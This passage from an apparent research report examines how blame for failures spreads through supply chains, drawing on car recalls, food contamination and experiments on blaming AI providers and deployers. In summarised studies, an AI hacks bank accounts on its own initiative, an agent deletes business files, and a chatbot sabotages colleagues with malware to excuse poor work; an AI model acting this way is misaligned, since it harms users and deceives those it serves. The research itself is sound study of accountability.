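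The recent studies conflict less than they seem to. The true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.4 percent to a rise of about 0.3 percent, based on Stephan's figures for the day of the recall and the day after. That range includes the 0.22 percent fall that Astvansh and Eshghi found. Stephan's thesis is good evidence against average losses of 2 or 3 percent, but it can't show that the effect is zero.

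Volkswagen is different mainly because the scandal was a surprise and involved deliberate deception. Its common shares fell about 29 percent more than expected in the first two days of trading, according to Barth and colleagues, so there was much more damage to pass along. They estimate the loss of reputation at up to five times the direct cost of the scandal. An average over routine recalls is a poor guide to a disaster like this one, and a few disasters could account for most of the blame a supplier ever faces.

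### Recalling in a crowd

There is less evidence on what firms do in response to blame than on share prices. *Hiding in the Herd* provides some by analysing the timing of 3,117 car recalls over 48 years. It separates leading recalls, which start a cluster, from following recalls, which come soon afterwards and appear to be prompted by the first. About 73 percent of recalls occurred in clusters, which on average lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 following recalls.

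The stock market penalty was up to 67 percent larger for leading a cluster of recalls than for following. If following costs a carmaker $60 million, leading could cost it $100 million, so a company that knows about a defect could save up to $40 million by waiting for another to go first. Once another company has, it has a reason to act quickly, because the advantage of following fades. The penalty for leading also grows with the time since the last cluster ended, so companies have less incentive to go first after a long gap.

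Waiting for a rival's recall is a form of distancing, and it leaves drivers in dangerous cars for longer. But hurrying to follow a rival's recall gets cars repaired sooner, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. Some recalls may also cluster innocently, because carmakers that share a supplier can discover the same fault at about the same time, and one recall can prompt other companies to check their own cars. The difference in penalties shows that carmakers have a motive to time their recalls close to others', but not how many deliberately do so.

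AI companies could face a similar temptation if they can choose when to disclose an incident. A fixed reporting deadline would give them less opportunity to act on it.

### Making suppliers pay for recalls

Carmakers can police suppliers through contracts that divide the cost of a recall. This is difficult because both firms may be able to prevent a failure, and neither can see how hard the other is trying. Suppose a recall costs $400 million, and the supplier and the carmaker can each spend $7 million on better work. Each firm's spending would lower the chance of a recall by three percentage points, saving an expected $12 million, so both efforts are worth making.

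But if the firms agree to split every recall equally, each saves only $6 million by spending $7 million, so neither spends it. No other fixed split would get both firms to spend the money, because each would need to bear more than 58 percent of the recall cost. If investigators can find out which firm caused the failure and that firm pays the whole cost, each saves the full $12 million by spending $7 million, so both spend it.

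*Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* examines two versions of this idea. In the first, investigators look for the cause of every failure, and the firm at fault pays the larger share. If that share were 80 percent, each firm in the example would save $9.6 million by being careful, still enough to make care worthwhile. In the second, they investigate only products that fail before an agreed age, and the firms split the cost of later failures at a fixed rate. If two thirds of the failures came early and the firms split the cost of the rest equally, each would save $10 million by being careful.

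In the paper's model, both contracts can produce the ideal amount of effort, but the carmaker and the chain as a whole earn more with selective investigation. As in the example of five providers with one reputation, traceability does not have to be perfect. A provider and a deployer could agree to investigate only some failures, such as those in the first months after launch, and still have good reasons to be careful.

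A carmaker often doesn't know how good a supplier is. The same paper shows that the carmaker can then offer a menu of contracts and learn about the supplier's quality from its choice. This reduces the cost of the carmaker's ignorance and improves the product. A model provider might try something similar, for example by offering lighter supervision to deployers that accept more of the liability. That offer would appeal more to careful deployers than to careless ones, although a deployer with few assets might accept liability it could never pay.

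Inspection is another tool. In *Managing Quality Risk in a Decentralized Supply Chain*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) model a chain in which the chance of selling a sound product depends on both the supplier's work on quality and the buyer's inspections. They also consider recall insurance.

The Takata airbag recall shows what can go wrong with such contracts. Fortune (2016) reported that carmakers would discuss how to split the recall costs with Takata once investigators had identified the root cause. By then, people had been complaining about the airbags for about 15 years, and Takata went bankrupt in 2017.

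These contracts also have the buyer police the seller, whereas the optimistic view expects model providers to police their customers. A carmaker can inspect a part before fitting it and can buy from another supplier, but a model provider would have to judge products that its customers build after they receive the model. The car industry's equivalent would be an airbag maker auditing Honda's brakes and refusing to sell to Honda if they were unsafe.

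Jacobs and Singhal, who measured what Volkswagen's misconduct cost its suppliers, advise firms to develop "responsible customers" using some of the principles they already use to select and monitor suppliers. They do not report that any supplier had followed this advice. The car industry's existing practice, in which carmakers vet their suppliers, would correspond to Hearthline vetting its model provider, but a small retailer has much less power over a large AI company than Honda had over Takata.

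## What food contamination shows about shared blame and common standards

The research on car recalls mostly measures what blame costs firms. Research on food contamination also covers how firms respond. Growers who lost sales because of somebody else's contaminated crop have written common safety rules, and researchers have checked whether the food became safer.

### One field of spinach

On 14 September 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told people not to eat bagged spinach. A strain of E. coli had made 50 people ill in eight states, and health officials in Wisconsin had linked the illness to bagged spinach the day before. On 15 September the FDA extended its warning to all fresh spinach. Shops and restaurants removed it, farms stopped harvesting, and for five days nobody in the United States sold any. Spinach from California's main growing area could not be sold for another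 ten days. In all, 204 people fell ill and three died (Calvin, 2007, *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*).

Investigators traced the outbreak to 1,002 pounds of spinach from a 2.8-acre field. Americans had eaten 680 million pounds of fresh spinach the year before. Natural Selection Foods, which packed spinach for 30 companies, had bagged the contaminated leaves for one of them, Dole. The search went fairly quickly because some patients still had the bags, which were marked with lot numbers. Even so, the FDA reached the field a month after the harvest and never learned how the bacteria got onto the leaves.

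When one grower's spinach was contaminated in 2006, every spinach grower lost sales. *Consumers' Response to the 2006 Foodborne Illness Outbreak Linked to Spinach* (Arnade, Calvin and Kuchler, 2010) uses four years of supermarket sales data to estimate how much the warning about spinach changed spending on each kind of leafy green.

| Product | Largest change | Week 26 | Week 68 | Whole 68 weeks |
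|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged spinach | −63% (week 3) | −17% | −10% | −20% |
| Loose spinach | −32% (week 1) | −2% | +15% | −1% |
| Bagged salads without spinach | −4% (week 11) | +3% | +3% | +2% |
| Loose iceberg lettuce | +13% (week 1) | +7% | +5% | +6% |
| All leafy greens | −7% (week 1) | 0% | 0% | −1% |

Shoppers spent $202 million less on bagged spinach over the 68 weeks after the outbreak, but only $61 million less on leafy greens as a whole. About 70 percent of the money they stopped spending on bagged spinach therefore went to lettuce and other salads. Shoppers also distinguished between bagged and loose spinach, and loose spinach eventually sold better than it would have without the outbreak. The data combine all brands, so they cannot show whether the more careful brands of bagged spinach lost less.

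Much of the lost spending came after the danger had passed. Arnade, Kuchler and Calvin (2011), in *Food Safety and Spinach Demand*, compared illnesses with servings eaten and calculated that the risk was already negligible when the FDA issued its warning.

### How the leafy-greens agreement binds its members

Until then, shared blame had not produced binding rules. American leafy greens had caused 24 outbreaks since 1996, yet the FDA's safety guidelines for growers remained voluntary, and growers generally received no higher price for following them. But many shops and restaurants required their suppliers to follow the guidelines, and most large growers reportedly paid outside auditors to confirm their compliance. The grower of the contaminated spinach had not arranged an audit before the 2006 season.

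After the outbreak, a group of retail and restaurant buyers demanded better practices. The FDA told the industry to take the lead and raised the possibility of compulsory rules. California legislators called for tougher standards, and Congress scheduled hearings. In *One rotten apple can spoil all the rest*, York recalls working as a buyer for restaurants in 2006 and joining other companies in calling for a common set of standards. York later became chief executive of the resulting organisation.

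That organisation, the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement, began work in the spring of 2007. Its members are handlers, the firms that move greens from growers to shops and restaurants. Under the original terms, as Calvin describes them, joining was voluntary and handlers decided each year whether to stay. A member could handle California greens only from growers who could show that they followed the agreed practices and used an approved system for tracing their produce. By 1 April 2007, 71 handlers, accounting for more than 99 percent of California's production, had signed. A grower who refused to comply could sell at a roadside stand or a farmers' market, which the agreement did not cover, but had almost no other way to reach customers.

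Members paid about 2 cents per 50 pounds of greens for inspections. The old guidelines had said only that water should be adequate for its intended use, but the new rules required growers to test well water before the season and every month during it. Scientists did not know what level of bacteria was safe for irrigating lettuce, so the industry adopted the federal standard for recreational waters.

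The agreement tackled the free-riding problem that the diffuse-blame view describes. Western Growers, the trade association that led the drive for the agreement, makes a similar comparison in *The food safety prisoners dilemma*. The title refers to a puzzle in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other but would both do better by cooperating.

Richards, Nganje and Acharya (2009) estimated how much free-riding could delay safety work in *Public Goods, Hysteresis, and Underinvestment in Food Safety*. They simulated 120 firms deciding when to pay their shares of a $4.5 million programme, using spinach prices and sales from before and after the outbreak. Firms that received the full benefit of their own spending invested after 2.2 weeks on average, while firms that could rely on one another waited 11 weeks. With 40 firms the wait fell to 4.3 weeks, and with 200 it rose to 14.5. The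 model assumes that an outbreak permanently cuts demand by a tenth, and real firms do not decide this mechanically, so the comparison between the cases is more informative than the number of weeks.

### Whether the greens became safer

The agreement has lasted, with its latest annual report published in November 2026 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *California LGMA Releases 2025–2026 Annual Report*). York writes that government auditors check farms that grow 90 percent of the lettuce Americans eat. But contamination has continued. In November 2018, romaine lettuce made 62 people ill in 16 states, and investigators identified a single California farming business as one source. Firms along the supply chain lost an estimated $79.6 million. The agreement's members then adopted stricter rules for testing and treating water from open sources such as canals.

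Most of the loss in 2018 fell on processors, the companies that wash and pack the lettuce. Bovay (2022), in *Food safety, reputation, and regulation*, reports that contracts with processors largely protected the growers. Processors therefore had a stronger financial reason than growers to prevent contamination, although growers had more control over the fields.

The same research found evidence that processors knew about the contamination before the public did. In the month before the warning, they bought substitutes for romaine, especially iceberg lettuce. The switch may have prevented some illnesses, but it also let processors protect their own sales without telling anyone else about the danger.

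Later outbreaks do not prove that the rules failed, since there might have been more without them. Aaron Adalja, Erik Lichtenberg and Elina Page tested whether such rules work by comparing the dates on which growers' organisations adopted them with records of recalls and outbreaks. Maryland Today's *Study Shows Mandatory Food Safety Guidelines Needed to Protect Public Health* reports that voluntary rules reduced neither recalls nor outbreaks. When government-backed organisations adopted rules, recalls fell but the number of outbreaks did not. Bovay, summarising the same research, adds that the government-backed rules reduced hospitalisations and deaths. They may therefore have made outbreaks less severe without making them rarer.

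California's agreement probably counts as government-backed, because the state's agriculture department supervises it. If so, the evidence suggests it helped somewhat, but less than its members might have hoped.

It is also unclear whether federal rules have made produce safer. American growers had to start complying with a federal produce safety rule in stages from 2017. Bovay counted an average of 31.8 produce outbreaks a year before then and 40 a year afterwards, up to 2019. The rule did not necessarily cause the increase, because better genetic testing may have helped officials detect outbreaks they would once have missed. Bovay thinks the rule had little effect partly because it requires certain practices rather than tests for contamination, and because many large growers already followed those practices.

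### Milk exporters that had done nothing wrong

A scandal in China shows that a firm may gain little from being careful. In September 2008 the public learned that Chinese dairies had been selling milk products containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk appear to have more protein. The scandal involved the dairy company Sanlu and 22 others, and at least 300,000 infants fell ill, according to Food Safety News (2014).

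Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined export records with the results of government inspections. They compared the change in each group of dairy firms' exports with the trend across Chinese industry, so that a general fall in trade would not be mistaken for an effect of the scandal. Export revenue fell by 84 percent at contaminated firms and by about 54 percent, or 64 percent as much, at firms without contamination. The firms without contamination suffered a much larger loss than Volkswagen's German rivals did in America.

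An uncontaminated dairy lost 54 percent of its export revenue and a contaminated one lost 84 percent, so staying clean saved 30 percentage points. If foreign buyers had blamed only the guilty firms, staying clean would have saved all 84. Shared blame removed almost two thirds of the reward for a dairy's own care. It also gave every dairy a strong reason to worry about the others' conduct, which a single dairy could do little to change.

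Firms that passed government inspections did no better than firms that nobody had inspected. Foreign buyers may have distrusted the inspectors or never seen the results. Chinese newspapers usually printed a full list of the contaminated firms, but foreign newspapers usually did not.

The spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about which firms were involved. Newer exporters suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had less experience with them. The structure of the supply chain also mattered, especially where separate firms handled successive stages of production. In such a chain, a foreign buyer may recognise the exporter but not know who produced the milk.

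Dozens of countries banned some Chinese dairy products, and those bans could have cut exports regardless of what customers thought. But the estimates changed fairly little when the researchers left those countries out. The study measured sales, not the later quality of the milk, so it cannot show whether the losses made any dairy more careful.

### How poor tracing protects the careless

When nobody can find the source of an outbreak, shoppers avoid every food that might be responsible. Careful firms lose sales too, so the careless firm bears only part of the loss it caused. Richards and colleagues recount that in 2008, officials first linked a salmonella outbreak to tomatoes, and the tomato industry lost at least $100 million before officials blamed jalapeño peppers instead.

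Small farms have particularly little reason to fear being blamed, because a contaminated crop from a small farm makes few people ill, and officials may never notice the outbreak, let alone trace it. Lichtenberg told Maryland Today that when nobody can identify who was at fault, no firm in the supply chain has much incentive to make food safe.

Lawsuits do not fill the gap. Tens of millions of Americans get food poisoning every year, but Bovay cites a count of 512 American food-poisoning cases that courts resolved between 1979 and 2014. About a third of them led to compensation.

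Firms could make their products easier to trace, but few seem eager to. American produce companies launched a voluntary tracing scheme after the spinach and salmonella outbreaks, but had not fully carried it out by 2022. In China, a food business with a tracing system may escape punishment after a safety problem, yet a survey of more than 1,100 seafood vendors found that only about a third had one. A firm that adopts tracing pays for it and becomes easier to blame. It also gets the full benefit only if the firms it buys from and sells to keep similar records.

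Finding the source of contamination is not enough if the public never learns the result. *What the FDA did not want you to read* (Marler, 2026) reports that the FDA blacked out parts of a document about a romaine outbreak in November 2024, and that an unredacted version later revealed them.

Safety does seem to improve when blame reaches the right firm. The US Department of Agriculture tests chicken from slaughterhouses for salmonella, and in 2008 it began publishing how each plant performed. Bovay and Michael Ollinger found that the share of contaminated samples then fell by three to five percentage points. Shoppers still couldn't see most of the plants' processes, but buyers could now tell which plants had poor results.

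The leafy-greens industry faced a much larger test in the summer of 2026. An outbreak of the parasite Cyclospora made almost 13,000 people ill and killed two. It was linked to iceberg lettuce from the central Mexican operation of Taylor Farms, an American produce company (Beach, 2026, *Taylor Farms leader says his company is taking steps*). The company had earlier denied responsibility. Health authorities had traced a 2013 outbreak to the same facility (Beach, 2026, *Taylor Farms says it's not responsible for Cyclospora outbreak*). Taylor Farms had helped to pay for a food-safety research centre after the spinach outbreak.

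Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, writes in *California Lettuce Was Never Implicated* that California's growers ploughed under a third of their lettuce although nobody had implicated them. Marler argues that better tracing would put the loss on one farm instead of most of the industry. The 2007 agreement did not require imported greens to meet its standards. When shoppers avoid all lettuce, growers who follow common rules can therefore lose sales because of farms that those rules do not cover.

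### Restaurants near a rival's outbreak

In 2015 an E. coli outbreak struck Seattle restaurants of the Mexican-style chain Chipotle. Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar (2019), in *On the tip of the brain*, found that among other restaurants, only Mexican ones close to a Chipotle gained in reputation, and only while the outbreak was prominent in people's minds. They conclude that rivals can benefit when a firm's failure comes from practices that set it apart from the rest of its industry.

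An experiment found that food poisoning at one restaurant chain can also hurt its competitors. Soobin Seo and SooCheong Jang gave 380 people an invented news story about an outbreak at a real chain, then asked whether they would visit other chains. An outbreak at a large chain such as McDonald's made people hesitate to visit its direct competitor Wendy's, but had little effect on smaller chains. An outbreak at a small chain such as Hardee's hurt both small and large competitors, and even Outback Steakhouse, which is not a fast-food restaurant. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* (2021) suggests that restaurants are vulnerable to one another's outbreaks partly because people think they all buy ingredients from the same places.

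The results differ from those for car recalls, where a top-selling model's recall hurt a smaller rival more than the rival's recall hurt the top seller. What people say they would do after reading an invented story may also differ from what they actually do. But the two restaurant studies are compatible if blame spreads when people think other firms share the cause. By that reasoning, news that a faulty AI model caused an accident should hurt every company that uses the model. If the news is instead that an integrator connected the model to the wrong manual, customers might switch to the deployer's rivals.

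Sharing a brand name can also make a restaurant less careful. After Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, independent restaurants improved their scores more than chains did. Franchised restaurants had worse scores than those the chain owned. Bovay reports that Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, the economists who found this, attribute it to free-riding on the brand's reputation. Nocke and Strausz's theory would predict such free-riding by local players.

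### When growers agree to common rules

Most industries that suffer from shared blame respond more slowly than California's spinach handlers did. *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks, Collective Reputation, and Voluntary Adoption* (Adalja and Lichtenberg, 2017) examines which growers' organisations adopt stricter safety rules. Organisations with more members were less likely to adopt them, which the researchers attribute to the higher cost of implementing them. Organisations were more likely to adopt them if their members sold a larger share of their crop, or if the crop made up more of total fruit and vegetable sales.

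Having more members therefore makes it harder for an organisation to act, while a larger market share lets its members keep more of the benefit. An organisation of ten firms that together sell 90 percent of a crop should find it easier to agree on rules than one of 1,000 firms that sell the same amount.

Organisations that had experienced more serious recalls were also more likely to adopt rules, but in theory they should act only if they expect future profits to rise by enough to cover the immediate costs. Later research by the same researchers and Page found that only outbreaks that put people in hospital prompted growers' organisations to adopt rules. After large tomato growers in Florida and California adopted common standards in 2007, Bovay found no sign that wholesale buyers wanted more of their tomatoes. Safer practices do not seem to earn growers much in ordinary times, so the benefit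 has to come mainly from avoiding the next outbreak.

California's spinach industry met these conditions unusually well. The outbreak was deadly and heavily publicised, and a small number of handlers controlled nearly all the greens. Two companies sold about 90 percent of bagged salads in shops. Large buyers were demanding change, regulators were threatening to impose it, and state law already gave industries a way to bind themselves to common rules. The outbreak and the pressure from buyers and regulators all came within a few months, so the case cannot show whether shared blame would have been enough on its own.

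Leading firms may also favour common rules because those rules burden their competitors. An association of large produce companies supported the federal safety law, and many of its members already met similar standards. Bovay sees the produce rule partly as a successful effort to protect those companies' shared reputation from smaller growers. In an earlier study of tomatoes, Bovay and Daniel Sumner estimated that American growers who had not yet adopted such standards would lose about 30 percent of their revenue if they complied.

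As in the car industry, most of the pressure in these cases ran from buyers to suppliers. Costco, Safeway and Walmart require audits of the farms that supply them, and California's handlers impose rules on growers. Growers of five crops told the USDA Economic Research Service (2019) about standards from commercial buyers, states, federal agencies and their own organisations. One weakness of audits is that the supplier often chooses the auditor. Under one British standard for food manufacturers, firms tended to pick certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

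The closest equivalent in AI would be a group of large deployers, such as hospitals and banks, refusing to buy from model providers that fail a common safety standard.

Model providers could try the handlers' method in reverse by agreeing to serve only deployers that meet certain basic rules. The handlers' threat was credible because those who signed controlled more than 99 percent of the crop. But if the companies that host leading models made such an agreement, a careless deployer could still switch to an open-weight model.

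## Whom people and investors blame when an AI product fails

When a car or a bag of spinach hurts somebody, the blame can only fall on people and firms. When an AI product does, people can also blame the AI system itself, which cannot lose customers or pay damages. If they blame the AI instead of the firms behind it, a model provider has less to fear from a failure than an airbag maker does.

### Where the blame on the machine goes

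Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four incidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, an AI-written diet plan that a man gave to a friend with kidney problems, an AI tool that leaked an author's manuscript after an editor used the tool, and an AI agent that deleted a business's files. Jurors divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. The researchers then explained that the law does not treat an AI as a person, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without the AI.

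Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks, 69 (36 percent) put some fault on the AI in at least one accident. They did so in 37 to 40 percent of verdicts on the manuscript and the deleted files, where the company had helped to cause the harm, but in only 10 to 16 percent of verdicts on the other two accidents. Jurors therefore seem to blame the AI more often alongside evidence against the company than in place of it.

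Three jurors began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript but moved the AI's share to different places.

| Verdict | Author | AI company | Editor | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B raised everybody's share in proportion. Juror C moved so much fault to the author and the editor that the company's share fell.

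By the standard that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 percent) wrongly shifted some of that fault to the victim or the user. That count includes jurors like B, who only kept the other parties' shares in proportion. Without them, the count is 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. Those 26 are about 7 percent of all the verdicts in the experiment, so the AI shielded the company only occasionally.

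The experiment also somewhat supports the idea that people blame whoever seems to have been in control. Jurors judged whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When one party ranked above another on these answers, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the company played no part in causing the harm, and it received no fault in 93 of the 106 verdicts they checked. A supplier that people consider uninvolved may escape blame even when someone used its AI to do the damage. But these jurors had read a clear account of who did what, which newspaper readers rarely get.

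A company's wealth may affect blame less than its control does. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Hans, who found no support for the simple theory that jurors make companies pay because the companies are rich. However, the jurors Hans studied did hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

In a final round, some jurors learned a legal rule under which a small change in fault could make a large difference to what the victim received. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts then crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned the rule. Liability rules may therefore affect what companies pay much more than whom people blame.

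The experiment cannot show how people divide blame between a model provider and a deployer, because it treats them as one company. Nguyen and colleagues reason that firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI can agree by contract who pays for an accident. Treating the two as one company is therefore sensible when studying damages, but not when studying reputation.

### What happens when a developer joins the story

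Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave the developer a separate role. They told British and American participants about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

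In some versions, Brown told the AI to hack the bank. In others, Brown asked only for money, and the AI chose to get it by hacking. A later experiment with 159 people added the AI's developer to the story. Where Brown asked for the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could help attack banks, but released it to beat competitors. Where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly.

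| Average blame (0 to 100) | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for hacking, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for hacking, developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| User asks for money, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, although it was further from the crime than the AI. When Brown had asked only for money, mentioning the developer lowered the average blame on Brown from 49.7 to 36.4. Blame on the AI did not change significantly. When Brown had ordered the hacking, mentioning the developer did not change the blame on Brown.

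The 13-point fall is only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing groups that the researchers recruited for separate experiments. The story that mentioned a developer also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That detail should have increased the blame on Brown, so the true effect of mentioning a developer may be larger.

If deployers benefit as users do, Hearthline would gain from telling reporters whose model its chatbot used. That would give the provider another reason to want a publicity clause like OpenAI's. The experiment did not include a deployer, though, and people may have less sympathy for a retailer than for a man who asked a chatbot for money.

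Not knowing about a danger apparently did not protect the developer from blame, contrary to the argument that ignorance makes a provider safer. Participants gave 78 points of blame to the developer that knew and 82 to the one that had not tested enough, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the two stories also had different users, and a criminal user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that knew. Participants also read that proper tests could have predicted the failure, so a provider whose ignorance seemed reasonable might receive less blame, as the carmaker in the student survey about faulty sensors did.

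Another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, the tool received 79 points of blame and the model 70. In Hearthline's chain, the integrator's software would be closer to the harm than the provider's model, so it might attract slightly more blame. But participants judged two pieces of software and weren't told which firms had made them.

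### Provider or deployer

There seem to be no experiments that ask people to divide blame between a named model provider and a separate deployer. The closest evidence is an opinion survey reported in YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. The company using the chatbot was the choice of 54 percent, while 26 percent chose the chatbot's developer and only 3 percent chose the customer.

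In the running example, policing stopped being worthwhile for a provider once its share of the blame fell below 16 percent. The survey's 26 percent can't be compared with that threshold because it is the proportion of people who chose the developer, and someone who chose the deployer might still put 40 percent of the blame on the developer, or none. Many people may also have taken the developer of the company's chatbot to mean the integrator, which actually built it. The survey is better evidence that people think of deployers first than that providers bear any particular share of the blame.

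Even the deployer may face fairly little blame. Consumers punish a brand less when an algorithm makes a harmful mistake than when a person does, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021). The research behind it, *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), proposes that people see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible for the harm. Other studies cited in *The AI Double Standard* found that people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. These findings are compatible, since people can blame a firm more than its robot but less than they would for an employee's mistake.

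That research is older than today's chatbots, and who gets blamed may change as AI systems do more on their own. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants gave the AI 74 points of blame when it chose the hacking itself, compared with 47 when it did not.

Incident records give some idea of whom the public blames. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. In almost 45 percent of them, the developer had also deployed the system, so there is often no need to divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer. Large technology companies were involved in 68 percent of those cases.

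In the cases most like Hearthline's, another business deployed a big company's language model. One involved *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned over transphobic and homophobic dialogue. Richards and colleagues found no recorded response to any incident of this kind. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, drew responses more often than other incidents did, making up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. Those responses came mainly from victims, parents and legislators.

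The database's editors began recording responses only in 2023 and rely on English-language news. A provider may also have apologised to its customer in private. But if people regularly directed their anger at model providers, some providers would probably have responded publicly, so the lack of recorded responses is mild evidence that people seldom do.

When companies did answer journalists or regulators, they often blamed someone else. After *Sports Illustrated* ran articles under the names of invented authors, its publisher tried to shift blame up the supply chain, saying it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that people wrote them. The developer of a sepsis prediction model that had made many more errors in a hospital than advertised tried to shift blame down the chain, pointing out that its customers could adjust the model themselves. Neither reply shows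 whether the public was persuaded.

### How distrust spreads from one AI to others

An AI failure can hurt a provider that nobody blames for it, by making people distrust AI in general. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung called this "algorithmic transference" in 2022. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, they found that an AI's wrong decision in a government welfare programme damaged opinions of similar AIs more than an official's wrong decision damaged opinions of other officials.

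*The AI Double Standard* extends this from competence to morality. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either did its job normally or deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally and, separately, how likely similar assistants in general were to do so.

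The misconduct raised the rating from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot involved and from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general, an increase nearly two thirds as large. But the rating for human assistants in general also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between chatbots and people was not statistically significant. Unlike in the welfare experiments, people did not generalise more readily from AI than from humans.

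The double standard appeared in a second experiment with 684 people. This experiment made it harder for participants to generalise from one assistant by naming it Ezal and asking for their views of all AIs and all humans, instead of assistants. One AI's misconduct still lowered participants' opinion of AIs as a whole, but they did not think less of humanity after one person's misconduct. The researchers suggest that people think AIs are more alike than humans are.

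Neither set of experiments tested whether anyone would stop buying AI products. An office chatbot that deliberately sabotages its colleagues is also very different from one that gives a wrong answer about a gas heater. Still, the results fit the view that blame for AI is diffuse, because participants thought worse even of AIs that had done nothing. A provider that polices its customers well therefore protects itself from only part of this distrust.

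It would help to know whether naming the model's maker changes this. If people learned that Ezal ran on one company's model, they might think worse of that model but not of others, much as American shoppers switched from spinach to lettuce.

### How a failure turns into a crisis

The marketing scholars Wang and Laufer (2025) argue in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* that distrust spreads from one firm to another only under two conditions. First, the other firm has to come to mind, because it shares an industry, a home country or a way of advertising itself with the firm in trouble. Second, the failure has to look like a symptom of a wider problem. They think AI failures usually meet the second condition because the public believes that AI systems are all much the same.

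They identify five types of crisis that are especially likely to spread.

| Type of crisis | Example | Who else came under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | *Sports Illustrated*'s invented authors | Other media companies, such as BuzzFeed |
| Job losses | Levi Strauss's plan to use AI-generated models | Other fashion brands |
| Technical failure | A Cruise robotaxi that injured a pedestrian | Other self-driving companies |
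| Privacy | Samsung engineers who put secret code into ChatGPT | Other firms whose staff use chatbots |
| Bias | A lawsuit over Workday's hiring software | Other makers and users of such software |

Wang and Laufer illustrate their conceptual typology with cases, but they don't measure how much any firm lost or compare these crises with AI failures that did not spread. The typology also concerns firms in the same industry, not suppliers and their customers.

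But two of their cases do cross a supply chain. After its engineers' mistake in 2023, Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools at work and considered building its own. OpenAI and its rivals lost users at a large company because of something that company's own staff had done, and the rivals would not have avoided this by being more careful than OpenAI.

In the other case, the reputational risk passed down the chain, from provider to customer. When the facial recognition company Clearview AI had a data breach in 2020, Bank of America publicly denied ever having been its client. Customers may thus disown a provider whose name embarrasses them, which gives the provider a reason to watch its own conduct but not to police its customers' conduct.

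Wang and Laufer advise a firm caught up in another firm's crisis to explain how it differs and to support this with technical documents or outside endorsements. A firm that claims to differ without real evidence is only distancing itself. But if customers check the evidence, firms that were careful beforehand benefit from the advice because they have real evidence to show.

Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, distinguish between an AI incident, a crisis for an organisation and a public scandal, which news reports tend to treat as the same thing. In their theory, the details of an incident affect whether people hold the AI, its developer, the deployer, another supplier or the user responsible. People then judge that party's competence, honesty and fairness. An incident becomes a scandal only if the public starts to treat it as a moral matter, and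 many incidents never become scandals.

The theory would explain why experiments disagree about whether an algorithm protects a brand. In some settings, people can react less harshly when an algorithm is involved, while in others they hold the firm responsible for its chatbot's failure. This paper is also conceptual, and draws on existing research without testing the whole sequence. Torkestani and Mansouri consider the evidence stronger for immediate effects on blame and trust than for lasting damage to a company's reputation or market performance, but a provider deciding whether to pay for policing every year has to consider the lasting damage.

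### What investors have shown so far

Share prices ought to reveal that damage, since they reflect what investors expect a company to earn for years to come. In early research on how the stock market reacts to AI incidents, Jiang and colleagues (cited in *Whose Risks Count?*) found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. This implies that investors respond to some incidents. Their response may be getting weaker, because the proportion of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. The finding does not show whether the failure of a customer's AI product lowers the model provider's share price.

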